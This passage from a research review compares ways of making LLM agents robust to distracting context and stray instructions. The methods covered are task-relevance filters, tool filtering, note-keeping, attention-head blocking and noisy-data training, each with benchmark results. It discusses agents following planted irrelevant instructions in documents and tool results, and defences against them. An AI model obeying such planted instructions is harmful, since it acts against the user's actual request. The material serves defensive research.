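TAB is a severe test for filters because every task is designed to depend on a cue in the environment. If users put everything the agent needs in their requests, the same filter would probably do much less harm.

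Task Shield did well on GPT-5.4 mini, but the gain did not carry over to MiniMax or Qwen. Mavali and colleagues explain that Task Shield relies on the defended model to judge relevance, so it works only if that model judges well. This is a little surprising, since without a defence GPT-5.4 mini resisted only 24% of distractors, while MiniMax resisted 50% and Qwen 52%. Recognising an irrelevant instruction when asked about it may be a different skill from ignoring it while working.

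A stricter design, CaMeL, uses a model that sees only the user's request to plan, and a separate part to handle tool results. Mavali and colleagues point out that the user then has to declare in advance what the agent may do. That is hard when each step depends on what the agent found in the last one.

### Showing fewer tools

*ToolChoiceConfusion* filters the list of tools instead. Its method, Causal Minimal Tool Filtering, needs a short contract for each tool that lists the information it requires and produces. A program then finds the shortest chain of tools that leads from the information the agent already has to the goal, and shows the agent only the next tool in that chain.

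Suppose a user wants to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 pm. The tool `update_event` requires an event ID, which the agent can get from `search_events`. The program therefore shows the agent only `search_events` at first, and only `update_event` once the agent has the ID. It never shows `create_event` or `delete_event`.

Four models each attempted 102 calendar, email and file tasks with a registry of 100 artificial tools, including planted distractors:

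| Tools shown at each step | Average number shown | Tasks completed | Wrong tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| All that could run now | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| The whole shortest chain | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| The next tool in the chain | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

The method also used about 90% fewer tokens than showing every tool. Keyword filters did worse than no filter, partly because they can leave out a tool the agent needs.

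Agents also did worse when they saw only the tools that could run now, which is surprising because that list should always include the right next tool. This may be because the descriptions of the other tools help the agent plan. If the agent can see that `update_event` needs an event ID it doesn't have yet, it has a reason to search for the event first. If the list leaves out `update_event`, `create_event` may look like the closest match to the request.

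The 99% reflects the planning program more than the agent, which has almost nothing to decide when only one tool is listed. The benchmark also gives the program the goal, the current state and accurate contracts. All of the improvement came from two models. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 48% to 94% and Nova 2 Pro Preview from 83% to 100%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite already completed every task when shown all 100 tools.

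The filter could do harm in Dana's case because it checks whether the assistant has a new date, but not whether that date is right. If the assistant's first email search finds the old request for 12 May, the filter will show only the tool for updating the calendar, and the assistant can no longer look for a later email. *ToolChoiceConfusion* suggests adding fallback tools when a call fails or the current state is uncertain. But no call has failed here, so the filter may not add them.

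### Keeping notes instead of the whole history

An agent can also keep short notes and drop the rest of its history. *SKILL.state* (Badhe, Tiwari and Chung, 2026) describes software that gives the model only its instructions, a structured set of notes and the latest tool result. The model reasons, updates the notes and chooses an action. The software then discards the reasoning and carries only the updated notes and the new result into the next prompt.

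In their noise test, Gemini 3 Flash ran a simulated warehouse with 500 shelves for 50 steps. Each tool result came with 5, 20 or 50 lines of random telemetry, such as robots' battery levels and humidity readings. The scores are the share of events that the agent handled correctly:

| What the model sees | 5 lines | 20 lines | 50 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Summary and last three steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
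| Notes and full history | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Notes and latest result | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Keeping notes helped the agent a great deal. Once it had notes, deleting the history didn't clearly help or hurt, but it did save tokens. Over 200 steps without telemetry, the agent used about 122,000 tokens with notes alone and 5 million with notes and the full history.

The telemetry was easy to dismiss because it was unrelated to the job and its heading labelled it background telemetry. An agent could still copy a wrong date from a lookalike email into its notes, and deleting the email afterwards would make the mistake harder to discover.

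An agent's performance depends heavily on how it shortens its history. In warehouse runs of 100 steps without telemetry, Badhe and colleagues compared several methods at about the same prompt length. Structured notes scored 0.94, a capped summary 0.52, automatic text compression 0.22, and keeping only the latest steps 0.18. The full history, which was much longer, scored 0.84. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, the agent solved 29.9% with a summary, 48.2% with the full history, and 58.3% with structured notes. The summary method had handled telemetry noise almost perfectly, so a noise test alone would have made it look much safer than it was.

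Structured notes also depend on a model that can maintain them. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.42 over 100 warehouse steps, and 68% of its failures came from accidentally overwriting or deleting entries.

Badhe and colleagues acknowledge that even a careful note-taker can't save a fact whose importance becomes clear only later. For example, the assistant has no reason to write down Dana's remark about being away for a wedding until Dana asks to move the meeting. With only its notes, it would move the meeting to a day when Dana is away, a conflict it could have noticed with the full history.

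### Blocking attention heads

Kukreja and colleagues recovered 57% of the lost accuracy in the small models they studied by blocking about ten attention heads. This is a filter inside the model, and it may have the same drawback as other filters, because the blocked heads can't attend to the client's latest email either.

The block may do little harm if it spares most of the middle-layer heads that draw on text containing an answer. Researchers could test this by applying the same block on questions that the model can answer only from the context, and comparing its accuracy with and without the block.

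A developer could instead switch the block on only when the context is irrelevant, but something would then have to judge relevance, which is the original problem. An agent's context also usually contains both needed and unneeded text. And the method requires access to the model's internals, which most users of closed models don't have.

### Training on noisy examples

Unlike filters, which leave the model unchanged, training is meant to make the model better at choosing what to use. Lee and colleagues, who made NoisyBench, built a training set called NoisyInstruct for this purpose. Each example has a question and its answer, and may add a hint, a distractor or both. This trains the model to use helpful text as well as ignore the rest.

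They compared several ways of using this material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the answers in the training set. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The Rationale-Aware Reward adds a second reward if the model uses a marked part of its reasoning to copy or paraphrase the helpful information. Another model checks that part against a reference.

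With the simple reward, Dana's assistant would earn full marks even if it chose 14 May by luck. To earn the added reward, it would also have to point to the right email.

Lee and colleagues report these scores, which are again harmonic means, with lookalike distractors:

| Model | No change | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Reward for answer | Reward for answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
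| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning made both Qwen models considerably worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting earlier abilities. They also tried three methods that rewrite prompts or maintain an external memory. These helped little and sometimes discarded information the task needed.

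The evidence reward added about two points to each score in the table. The small DeepSeek model's score quadrupled from start to finish, but its arithmetic mean rose 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the reward for correct answers.

Lee and colleagues report too large a gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents. They give its average after training with both rewards as 55.5, an increase of 55%, but the eleven scores in that row of their table have a harmonic mean of 44.6, an increase of 25%.

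The largest model gained only about 2% to 7% across the three types of distractor. With lookalikes, its scores fell slightly on the two customer-service datasets, the closest to agent work, from 21.9 to 21.3 on retail and from 38.7 to 38.3 on airline. Lee and colleagues say that training with the evidence reward also improves performance without distractors, but their main comparison covers only tests with them.

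Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained agents on full tasks and did compare clean scores. Their method, NoisyAgent, starts with clean tasks and gradually adds muddled user requests and faulty tool results, to at most half of the runs. It makes a type of noise harder once the agent's success with that noise is within five percentage points of its clean success. These are simple averages over the six kinds of task they tested:

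| Model | Training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Without noise | 28.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | With noise | 29.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Without noise | 35.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | With noise | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Adding noise during training raised scores on noisy tasks by about four or five points without lowering scores on clean ones, but too much noise lowered both. When the researchers added noise to every training run, Qwen3-8B scored 13.3 on noisy delivery tasks, compared with 16.0 after training without noise. Its clean score fell from 21.3 to 14.8.

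#### Does the training carry over to other noise?

A model trained on distractors may learn to select relevant information, or it may only learn what one generator's distractors look like. Many tests don't show which has happened because their noise is so similar to the training noise. NoisyInstruct, used for training, and NoisyBench, used for testing, have different questions, but Lee and colleagues generated the lookalike distractors for both by the same procedure. NoisyAgent's seven kinds of training noise all have close counterparts in AgentNoiseBench, the benchmark used to measure its performance under noise, and the two papers share several authors.

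Some evidence suggests that training carries over to a different layout. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to do jobs such as translating or polishing a document that contained three stray instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples in which the user's request and the document were in one message. Its pass rate on new examples with this layout rose from 54% to 66%. The rate rose from 60% to 75.5% when the request was in the system prompt, but only from 63.4% to 66.3% when the document came one message before the request.

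The same generator produced all the stray instructions, so the result shows transfer to a new position but not to a new kind of noise. The test also never requires the model to use an instruction it finds in the document, so a model that had learned to ignore all such instructions would pass, though it would probably fail on TAB. Su and colleagues found no loss on two general tests of instruction-following, but those tests measure whether a model obeys its user, not whether it uses a cue in a file.

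*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training data with up to three competing instructions and three irrelevant blocks of data. A separate block identifies the instruction and data the model should use, and the correct output stays the same regardless of the other text. This could suit software whose developer knows which text matters, but emails in a person's inbox don't come with labels showing which one an agent needs.

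*Agent-Reflex* provides a better test of transfer because it tested its agent on AgentNoiseBench, whose tasks and noise generator it had not used in training. To train the agent, it collected 24,510 real tool errors, mostly unavailable servers, refused permissions, timeouts and the like, and injected similar errors into 557 simulated environments. It then compared successful and failed attempts at the same tasks, extracted advice on how to recover, and trained Qwen3-8B to act on this advice without being shown it.

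After training, the agent's score on τ²-bench tasks with tool noise rose from 14.1 to 38.4. Its score without noise also rose, from 26.2 to 62.1, so much of the gain may be general ability. If tool noise had still reduced the score by the same proportion as before training, the noisy score would have been about 33.4, so only about 5 of the 24 points gained suggest better resistance to tool noise. Noise in the user's messages didn't lower the original model's score but lowered the trained model's by 14%, though the trained model still scored twice as high as the original.

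Across both halves of AgentNoiseBench, noise led the trained agent off course in 28.5% of runs, compared with 56.1% for the original model. Among the types of tool noise, the trained agent's advantage was largest for misleading results, even though the errors injected during its training were mostly outright failures. This is encouraging evidence that training on failures also helps agents handle distractors. The evidence would be stronger with a control agent that had the same training without the injected errors, because a generally better agent would also go off course less often.

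The benefits may not extend to all other clean tasks. In *Agent-Reflex*'s reproduction of NoisyAgent, the trained model scored 35.6 on BFCL, a test of tool calling, while the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 40.4. The trained model did better than the untrained one on three of the other four clean benchmarks. The comparison doesn't include a copy trained without noise, so the drop on BFCL may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the noise.

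A fairer experiment would train two copies of a model for the same time on the same tasks, one with tool failures and one without. It would then test both on lookalikes, unrequested instructions and the cues in TAB. If the copy trained with failures followed fewer distractors but also used fewer cues, it would have learned to discount what it reads in general, including information it needs.
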